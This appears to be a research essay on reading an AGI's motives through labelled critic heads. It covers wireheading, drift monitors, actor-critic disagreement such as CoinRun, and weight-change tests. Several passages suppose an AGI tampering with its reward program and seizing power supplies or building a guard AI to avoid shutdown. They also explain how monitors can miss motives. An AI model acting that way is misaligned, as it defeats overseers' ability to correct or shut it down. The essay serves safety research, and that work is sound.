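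The same dilemma affects the labels. Suppose a head labelled "solar panel progress" learns from a program that scores new designs, and the AGI considers taking over the program and making it report a perfect score forever. A fully accurate head would correctly predict a very high signal for this plan. An engineer who relied on the label would wrongly conclude that the AGI had thought of an excellent solar panel. In this case, the label becomes less accurate because the head has learned more about its signal.

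People seem to fall between the two extremes. Most want to feel good, but they also care about other things and would not spend their lives attached to a wire that gave them pleasure. Byrnes's indifference to cocaine suggests how a critic can stay between them. An AGI might know that tampering would raise its reward, yet its critic heads might rate the idea low because it had never tried it. The heads, rather than its knowledge about future reward, would determine what it wanted, but one successful attempt at tampering could end this indifference.

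A reader proposed leaving the reward out of the world-model's inputs so that the AGI would have no concept of reward to pursue. He admitted that this would fail once the AGI started looking through its own memory. An AGI that planned to wirehead wouldn't be harmless, because it would expect people to shut it down and repair it. It would therefore have a reason to seize the power supply or build another AI as a guard before it started wireheading.

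Byrnes's answer to the dilemma is to judge an update by whether it brings a head closer to what the designer intended, not by whether it makes the head more accurate. By that standard, learning that tampering is rewarded is a bad update, even though it improves the predictions. He has no method for blocking such updates. Engineers also can't judge a head by its prediction error alone, because the error would fall when the head learned this, which is the case they most want to prevent.

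### Checking for drift

Byrnes is more hopeful about noticing that something is wrong than about knowing what to do next. A simple monitoring program could look for several signs that an AGI's preferences no longer fit its situation:

- A head that outputs a range of possible values might give an unusually wide one.
- Heads that normally rise and fall together might come apart in a new way.
- The error in the predicted reward might flip between positive and negative as the AGI attended to different aspects of the same plan, rather like a person who feels torn.
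- The world-model might settle on an interpretation that it considers very improbable, which would suggest confusion.

The second sign would catch some of the failures above. If the food head fell to zero while a head for the smell of dinner stayed high, an engineer would know that one of them needed checking. Engineers could also train several heads on the same signal from different starting points. Their predictions would agree for familiar plans but might differ for unfamiliar ones, where each head would be extrapolating from its training.

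Agreement among critics is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that using a group of reward models reduced the exploitation of errors but did not eliminate it. Groups worked better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage of learning from text) than when they differed only in later training. Even then, all the members sometimes made the same mistake. Critic heads on one shared network would have even more in common. If every liar in the videos hesitated, ten deception heads could all learn to detect hesitation and output similar wrong values for a fluent lie.

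When a warning appears, the simplest response is to treat the plan as bad, so that the AGI drops it. Byrnes points out that this could leave an AGI unable to do anything, since every interesting plan is unfamiliar in some respect. He doesn't mind if an AGI sometimes freezes, as long as it isn't in charge of something urgent, such as a falling aeroplane. But if it froze all the time, its programmers would make the monitor less sensitive until the AGI became useful, and he doesn't know whether the remaining caution would be enough.

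The only direct way to test whether a head still predicts the signal it is labelled with is to compare its output with fresh true signals, which engineers can get by continuing to measure the signal or by having people label new examples. If a head badly misreads one plan in 100, a test on 300 random plans has about a 95% chance of including at least one of its mistakes. But the plans an AGI chooses differ from a random sample, because selecting plans by score favours the ones its critic overrates. Engineers should therefore collect some of the fresh signals from the highest-scoring plans, though they can do this safely only for plans whose failure would be tolerable.

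## Whether the policy follows the critic heads

A critic head can pass all of these tests without explaining anything the agent does. Suppose the dog's food head correctly reads 7 for the kitchen, and the dog walks there. If the dog compared the kitchen with the slippers and chose the kitchen because it expected food, the reading explains the walk. If the dog went from habit, the reading accurately predicts food but doesn't explain the walk. The fourth premise of the argument was that the agent's choices depend on the heads. Whether that is true depends on the agent's design, particularly on when the agent consults its critic.

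### Where the critic comes in

The simplest agents score every available action and take the one with the highest composite value. The *Ms. Pac-Man* player worked roughly like this. Only its heads' outputs distinguished one move from another, so its policy necessarily followed them. This method works only when there are few enough actions to score one by one.

An actor-critic agent normally uses its critic only in training, so an engineer could delete the critic afterwards without changing the agent's actions. The critic heads are still some evidence about the agent's motives, because they helped to form its habits, but their output when the agent acts does not influence what it chooses.

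A planner consults its critic before it acts. In Byrnes's design, the Thought Generator proposes a thought, which survives or disappears according to its score. AlphaZero does something similar with moves in a board game. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, describe how its search rates each move by the average value of the positions it has led to, plus a bonus:

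bonus = c × policy's probability for the move × √(visits to all moves) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

The constant c sets how widely the search explores. If c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits, an untried move gets a bonus of 5 if the policy gave it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.1 if the policy gave it 0.01. Values run from −1 to 1, so the search will try the likely move at once and may not reach the unlikely one for a long time. The critic's values can't lead the search to choose a plan that the policy hardly ever generates. A planner's critic heads can therefore explain why the search chose one plan over the others it considered, but not why it considered those plans in the first place.

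Many language models learn with no critic at all. Engineers score the model's finished answers and make the better ones more likely. The four designs respond differently when an engineer takes one head out of the composite value:

| Design | When it consults the critic | Effect of removing one head |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest composite value | At every choice | Choices can change at once |
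| Actor that learned from a critic | Only in training | None until the actor learns more |
| Planner | Whenever it evaluates a plan | Evaluated plans can change at once, but habits stay |
| No critic | Never | No head to remove |

### Measuring a head's influence

When an agent does choose by adding up its heads, an engineer can work out which of them mattered. Suppose the dog chooses between two actions with these readings:

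| | Comfort | Food | Pain | Composite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 50 | 6 | −3 | 53 |
| Action B | 50 | 2 | −1 | 51 |

The dog takes A. It would still take A without the comfort head, by 3 to 1, or without the pain head, by 56 to 52. Only removing the food head would change the choice, with B winning by 49 to 47. The comfort readings are many times larger than the food readings, but they don't affect the choice because the dog will be equally comfortable either way.

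MacGlashan and colleagues turned this idea into a measure of a component's influence in a given state. The measure is the distance between the action the best policy would take and the action the best policy would take if the reward had never included that component. Distance makes sense in their simulations because the actions are quantities, such as how hard to fire each engine.

Calculating this exactly would mean training a new agent for every component, so they use two shortcuts. They keep the existing heads and ask only how the next choice would change. And instead of searching for the best action, they calculate the gradient, which shows which small change to the current action would raise the composite value fastest, and by how much:

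influence = step size × length of (gradient with all the heads − gradient without this head)

Dividing each result by the total for all the heads gives every head a share of the influence.

The composite value is a sum, so the difference between the two gradients is the gradient of the missing head's weighted output. The shortcut therefore measures how steeply a head's output changes around the current action. A head that outputs 50 for every action scores zero, as it should. But because the shortcut covers only small changes, it can't show whether the spacecraft would have picked a completely different landing site without the head.

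On the obstacle course, the reward for moving forward had the most influence for almost all of one run. The penalty for falling overtook it twice, when the robot was in danger of dropping into a pit and when an obstacle brought it to a standstill. In the spacecraft simulation, the penalty for crashing had a large influence early in training, which later shrank, while the landing reward had almost none at first. The extra rewards for good position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout, and the researchers suspected that the agent relied on them too much.

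The actors in these agents chose actions without using the critic heads, so strictly speaking, the measure shows how each head was training the actor at that moment. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between heads and decisions is weaker still when a policy learns from the rewards it actually receives.

Removing one head at a time can also miss a motive. Suppose the kitchen scores 4 for food and 4 for warmth, and the garden scores 3 for curiosity. Removing either the food head or the warmth head leaves the kitchen ahead by 4 to 3, but removing both would send the dog to the garden. An engineer could test every combination of ten heads, since there are only 1,023, but not every combination of a thousand.

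### When the actor and the critic disagree

The best-known example of an actor and critic disagreeing comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The game gives no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

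The researchers then compared the critic's outputs for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. An engineer could reasonably have labeled this critic "coin", because the coin was the only source of reward, but that label would have been wrong.

A more accurate label would not have predicted the agent's behaviour either. The critic's output was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the end wall. When the researchers changed the game so that the agent could pass through this wall, it kept going right all 114 times it got there. An agent that followed its critic would have stopped at the wall or come back after passing through. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, and the two had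 never conflicted in training.

Langosco and colleagues warn that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one. Even then, if an accurate coin head's prediction fell as the agent ran past the coin, an engineer could see that the agent wasn't acting on that head. So it's worth comparing the agent's actions with those its critic would have chosen, as well as reading the heads.

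More varied training helped, though designers can only vary cues they have thought of. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

Actors and critics also need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent needs to know only whether to accept or reject the part in front of it to act well, but it also needs to know how many parts remain to predict its future reward.

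Researchers compared agents whose actor and critic shared their early layers with agents whose actor and critic were separate networks. In the group of games that includes CoinRun, separating the networks left the actor's with 23% more information about the agent's actions and the critic's with 48% less. The critic's network also carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, while the actor's carried 20% less. A critic that recognises particular levels may predict rewards in them very well without having learned anything that applies to other levels.

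Having the actor and critic share a network doesn't solve the problem. Bista points out that training the shared layers to improve one may make the other worse. AlphaZero uses a single network for its policy and value outputs, and Grupen and colleagues found that the two often contradict each other. They trained it on noughts and crosses, which has so few positions that they could check every one. AlphaZero soon played perfectly, but many of its value predictions were wrong, and sometimes it confidently predicted a loss in a position it could win. In one such position, the policy output still picked the winning move.

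The cause is that training penalises errors in each output separately and never penalises disagreement between them. To measure the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues compare the policy's probabilities with those that the values alone would suggest. If the policy gives the kitchen 0.9 and the slippers 0.1, but the values suggest 0.5 each, the measure is:

0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.37

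The measure of disagreement would be 0 if AlphaZero's policy and value outputs agreed. To reduce it, the researchers made AlphaZero choose some of its training moves by looking one move ahead with the value output alone. They also gave it extra training on rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped boards for which its predictions were inconsistent. Together, these changes reduced the disagreement by up to 76% and the average error in the value predictions by up to 55%.

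AlphaZero's search had hidden the problem. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), which presents the same analysis, adds that AlphaZero no longer played perfectly when the researchers switched off the search and used the policy output alone. A system can therefore perform very well with no sign that its policy and critic disagree.

### Language models with and without critics

The usual way to train a language model without a critic is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, a program or another model scores each answer, and the training subtracts the group's average from each score. If one answer out of four is correct, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. Every word of the correct answer then becomes more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and every word of the others becomes less likely, with a strength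 of 0.25. Some versions also divide these differences by the scores' standard deviation. Nothing in this procedure predicts reward, so there is no critic to split into heads.

The main alternative is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a critic to predict the final score from each point in an unfinished answer. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers largely gave up critics after DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did well with GRPO. Critics took up memory, complicated the software and often made poor predictions.

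Interest in critics revived in 2026, mainly because models now work on long tasks. Trying a long task 16 times to get one comparison takes a lot of compute, and a single score at the end doesn't show which of many steps went wrong. *ClawGym II* (2026) treats PPO and GRPO as the two mainstream ways to train agents. *NINJA* (2026), which trained models to find the source of software faults, got better results from PPO than from a method without a critic. *T1* (2026) describes an agent for command-line tasks that has 122 billion parameters and a separate critic network of the same size.

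Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. In mathematics, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO once there were about 1,000 attempts per update. On long command-line tasks, it needed about 2,000 to match PPO. Critics were most worthwhile when computing power was limited.

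This revival does little for anyone who wants to read a model's motives. The critic in *T1* has a single output, the total. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) point out that developers discard the critic after training, so it can't be consulted when the model is in use. They therefore show the critic information that the model never sees, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. With only one answer per question, their method equalled or beat one that needed 16. But a high reading from such a critic means that the answer is on course to match the answer key, whether or not the model expects to be right.

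Some versions of PPO also depend on the critic much more than others. The actor can learn mainly from changes in the critic's predictions or mainly from the final reward. Wei and colleagues tested three settings, in which the final result had a weight of about 0.00005, 0.14 or 0.51 at the first step of a long task. In *T1*, only the final result counts, and the critic's prediction serves as a baseline. If an answer earns 1 and the critic predicted 0.7, the answer becomes more likely with a strength of 0.3. If the critic predicted 0.2, the strength is 0.8. Over many answers, a bad baseline makes learning slower and more erratic but doesn't change what the actor learns on average. An actor trained this way could therefore become very good at earning a reward that its critic predicts badly.

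### Habits and new plans

Byrnes raised the problem of habits himself. In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, he imagines that an omnipotent alien removes a man's desire to be admired by people he looks up to. The man tells a joke, everybody laughs, and he feels nothing. After a few more such evenings he stops telling jokes, but he takes much longer to stop doing things that are less directly connected with admiration.

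With separate heads, dropping admiration from the sum would immediately lower the value of telling jokes. But the man's policy learned from his total reward, so his habits would stay the same. Jokes would still occur to him, and now and then he would tell one without thinking. Whenever he thought about it first, telling the joke would no longer appeal to him and he would keep quiet.

Byrnes considers this safe enough because he expects the danger to come from new plans. An agent can't have a habit of carrying out a plan it has just invented, so the critic would have to score it.

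One weakness of this reply is that an old habit can have new effects. The CoinRun agent had never run through a wall before, and it didn't need a new plan to do so. An AGI might likewise have a habit of asking for more computing power whenever a task went slowly. That habit would be harmless in a laboratory but might not be when the AGI was managing a power grid, and the AGI would never have had a new idea for its heads to score.

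Language models are a more serious counterexample, because they can solve unfamiliar problems without a critic. Wei and colleagues tested their models on mathematics problems from outside the training set, and all the models wrote their solutions without a critic, even those trained with one. A model that reasons in writing can try an approach, find a mistake and switch to another. It evaluates its ideas, as Byrnes says a planner must, but does so inside the policy, where nothing is labeled.

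Byrnes limited his claim to brain-like designs, where it is more plausible because the critic scores every thought. But a brain-like AGI might learn to compare plans by reasoning in words and then act on the conclusion. Its critic heads would then score the thought "do what the analysis recommends". If following such analyses had usually turned out well, the heads might give that thought much the same scores whatever the current analysis recommended.

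Old readings could help explain habits that began as plans. If the AGI once had to think about asking for more computing power, its heads scored the idea at the time. Engineers who had stored those readings could look up why the habit started, even after the AGI had stopped thinking about it. This wouldn't help with a habit like the CoinRun agent's, which built up through trial and error and was never a plan.

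Alex Turner gives a more general reason to look at the policy in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward strengthens whatever routines led to it, and that this needn't make an agent want reward. Suppose a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a reward button. The presses strengthen routines such as grabbing any rubbish in the middle of the robot's view. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it has no motive to press it, because thoughts about the button never led to reward. It may even have a motive not to, since pressing the button would train it to keep pressing and to leave the rubbish on the floor.

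Suppose this robot has a head trained on button presses. An accurate head would give a very high reading for seizing the button, and an engineer who saw it might shut the robot down. If Turner is right, the robot would have gone on tidying without trying to seize the button. An engineer who relies on the heads can therefore infer a motive that the agent doesn't have, as well as miss one that it does.

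Turner added a note in 2023 that his essay is about agents that learn a policy directly, without a world-model, by methods such as PPO. His argument is weaker for an agent that takes whichever action its critic rates highest. He accepts that such an agent would cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug if it had a complete and correct table of values, but argues that no real agent has such a table because none tries everything. Byrnes's planner falls between these cases, because it pursues what its heads rate highly, but the heads have learned mostly from what it has already tried.

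### Choices computed from named predictions

A designer can make the fourth premise true by having the agent choose actions using only named predictions. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) built such agents in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*. They noted that anyone can train a network to predict interesting things about an agent's future and compare the predictions for two actions. But this comparison explains the agent's preference only if the agent uses those predictions.

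Their agents choose actions in two stages. One network predicts, for each action, how much of each named quantity will build up if the agent then follows its own policy. For the spacecraft, these quantities included changes in speed and tilt, the use of each engine and whether it landed safely. A second network, the combining function, turns the predictions into a single value for the action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Unlike in Byrnes's critic heads, the predicted quantities needn't be parts of the reward. The combining function learns how much each quantity matters and whether more of it is good or bad.

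A learned combining function brings back the risk of leakage, in which predictions carry information not described by their names. Lin and colleagues partly guarded against this by training the combining network separately from the network that makes the predictions. Errors in an action's estimated value changed only the combining network, so training the agent to choose well didn't directly distort the predictions.

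The combining function needn't be a sum, so Lin and colleagues needed another way to divide the credit for a choice. Suppose the function multiplies the food prediction by the safety prediction. Action A's predictions are 3 for food and 2 for safety, so its value is 6. Action B's predictions are both 1, so its value is 1. Their method moves in a straight line from B's predictions to A's and adds up how much the change in each prediction raises the value along the way. Here, food accounts for 3 points of A's 5-point lead and safety for 2.

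The method then finds the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In the earlier choice between totals of 53 and 51, action A's value was 4 higher for food, 2 lower for pain and the same for comfort, so food alone is a sufficient explanation.

The restriction did little harm to performance. In the spacecraft simulation and in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the new agents eventually performed as well as ordinary ones. The third test was a strategy game called Tug of War, in which two players send troops along two lanes to destroy each other's bases. An agent with 17 named predictions won nearly every game against the opponent it had trained with.

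The explanations also exposed mistakes. In Cart Pole, the agent correctly pushed the cart left when it was about to run off the right end of the track. In the mirror-image situation, the agent pushed left again, towards the nearer edge. The explanation showed that the agent was giving too much weight to the angle of the pole and not enough to the edge.

In Tug of War, the agent lost a game to an unfamiliar opponent because it barely defended its base in the bottom lane, although it had the resources to defend it. It correctly predicted that more troops would save the base, but it gave more weight to the damage it might do in the top lane. The researchers found that the agent had probably never lost to an attack like this in training. The named predictions were accurate enough, but the agent weighed them badly, and someone reading the heads without the combining function would have missed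 this.

Lin and colleagues didn't test whether their explanations helped other people. The designer also has to supply quantities that cover everything the agent needs for a good decision, which is much easier in Tug of War than for an AGI. Still, the approach suggests a change to Byrnes's design. In his brain model, one large predictor estimates a thought's overall rating and can use anything active in the Thought Generator. If an AGI had to calculate that rating from labelled heads alone, no unlabelled motive could affect the rating directly, but the AGI also couldn't act on good reasons that had no head.

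### Changing the weights while the agent runs

Byrnes wanted engineers to be able to change an AGI's motives quickly. For example, an engineer could triple the weight on honesty, and the AGI would score its next plan with the new weight. This works for a planner, or for an agent that takes the action with the highest composite value, but it has no effect on an actor that no longer uses its critic to choose actions. If the CoinRun agent had had a coin head, setting that head's weight to zero after training would not have changed the agent's behavior.

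Engineers could give such an actor a simple kind of planning by having it suggest several actions and letting the critic pick one. The heads, including their errors, would then affect every choice. AlphaZero's values were least accurate for positions it had rarely or never visited in training, and an AGI's new plans would be unfamiliar in the same way. Making an agent follow its heads more closely therefore helps only if the heads are accurate.

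Changing the weights can also test quite exactly whether a head matters. Action A beat action B by 53 to 51 because it scored 4 points higher on food and 2 lower on pain. If the engineer gradually lowers the weight on food from 1, the two actions should tie at 50 points each when the weight reaches 0.5, and below that the dog should switch to B. A switch at about 0.5 would be strong evidence that the dog is acting on its heads. If it still takes A when the weight is zero, something other than the food head is responsible for the choice.

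The test shows only what the agent would choose with its present heads, not how it would behave after adapting to the new weights. Some versions of the test would also be reckless, such as removing the honesty head from a working AGI to find out whether it was needed. Engineers can instead take a past decision and recompute it with different weights, without letting the AGI act on the result. For a planner, they would have to repeat the whole search, because different scores would lead it to consider different plans.

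A monitoring-only head has a weight of zero from the start. It may show that a plan involves influence, but changing the weights cannot show that the AGI chose the plan for that reason.

If removing a head doesn't change the agent's choice, another head may be supporting the same choice, or the agent may not be using its critic at all. An engineer can tell which by setting every head's weight to zero, so that all plans score the same. A dog that chose by those scores would then have no reason to prefer one room to another, so if it still walks straight to the kitchen, it is acting from habit.
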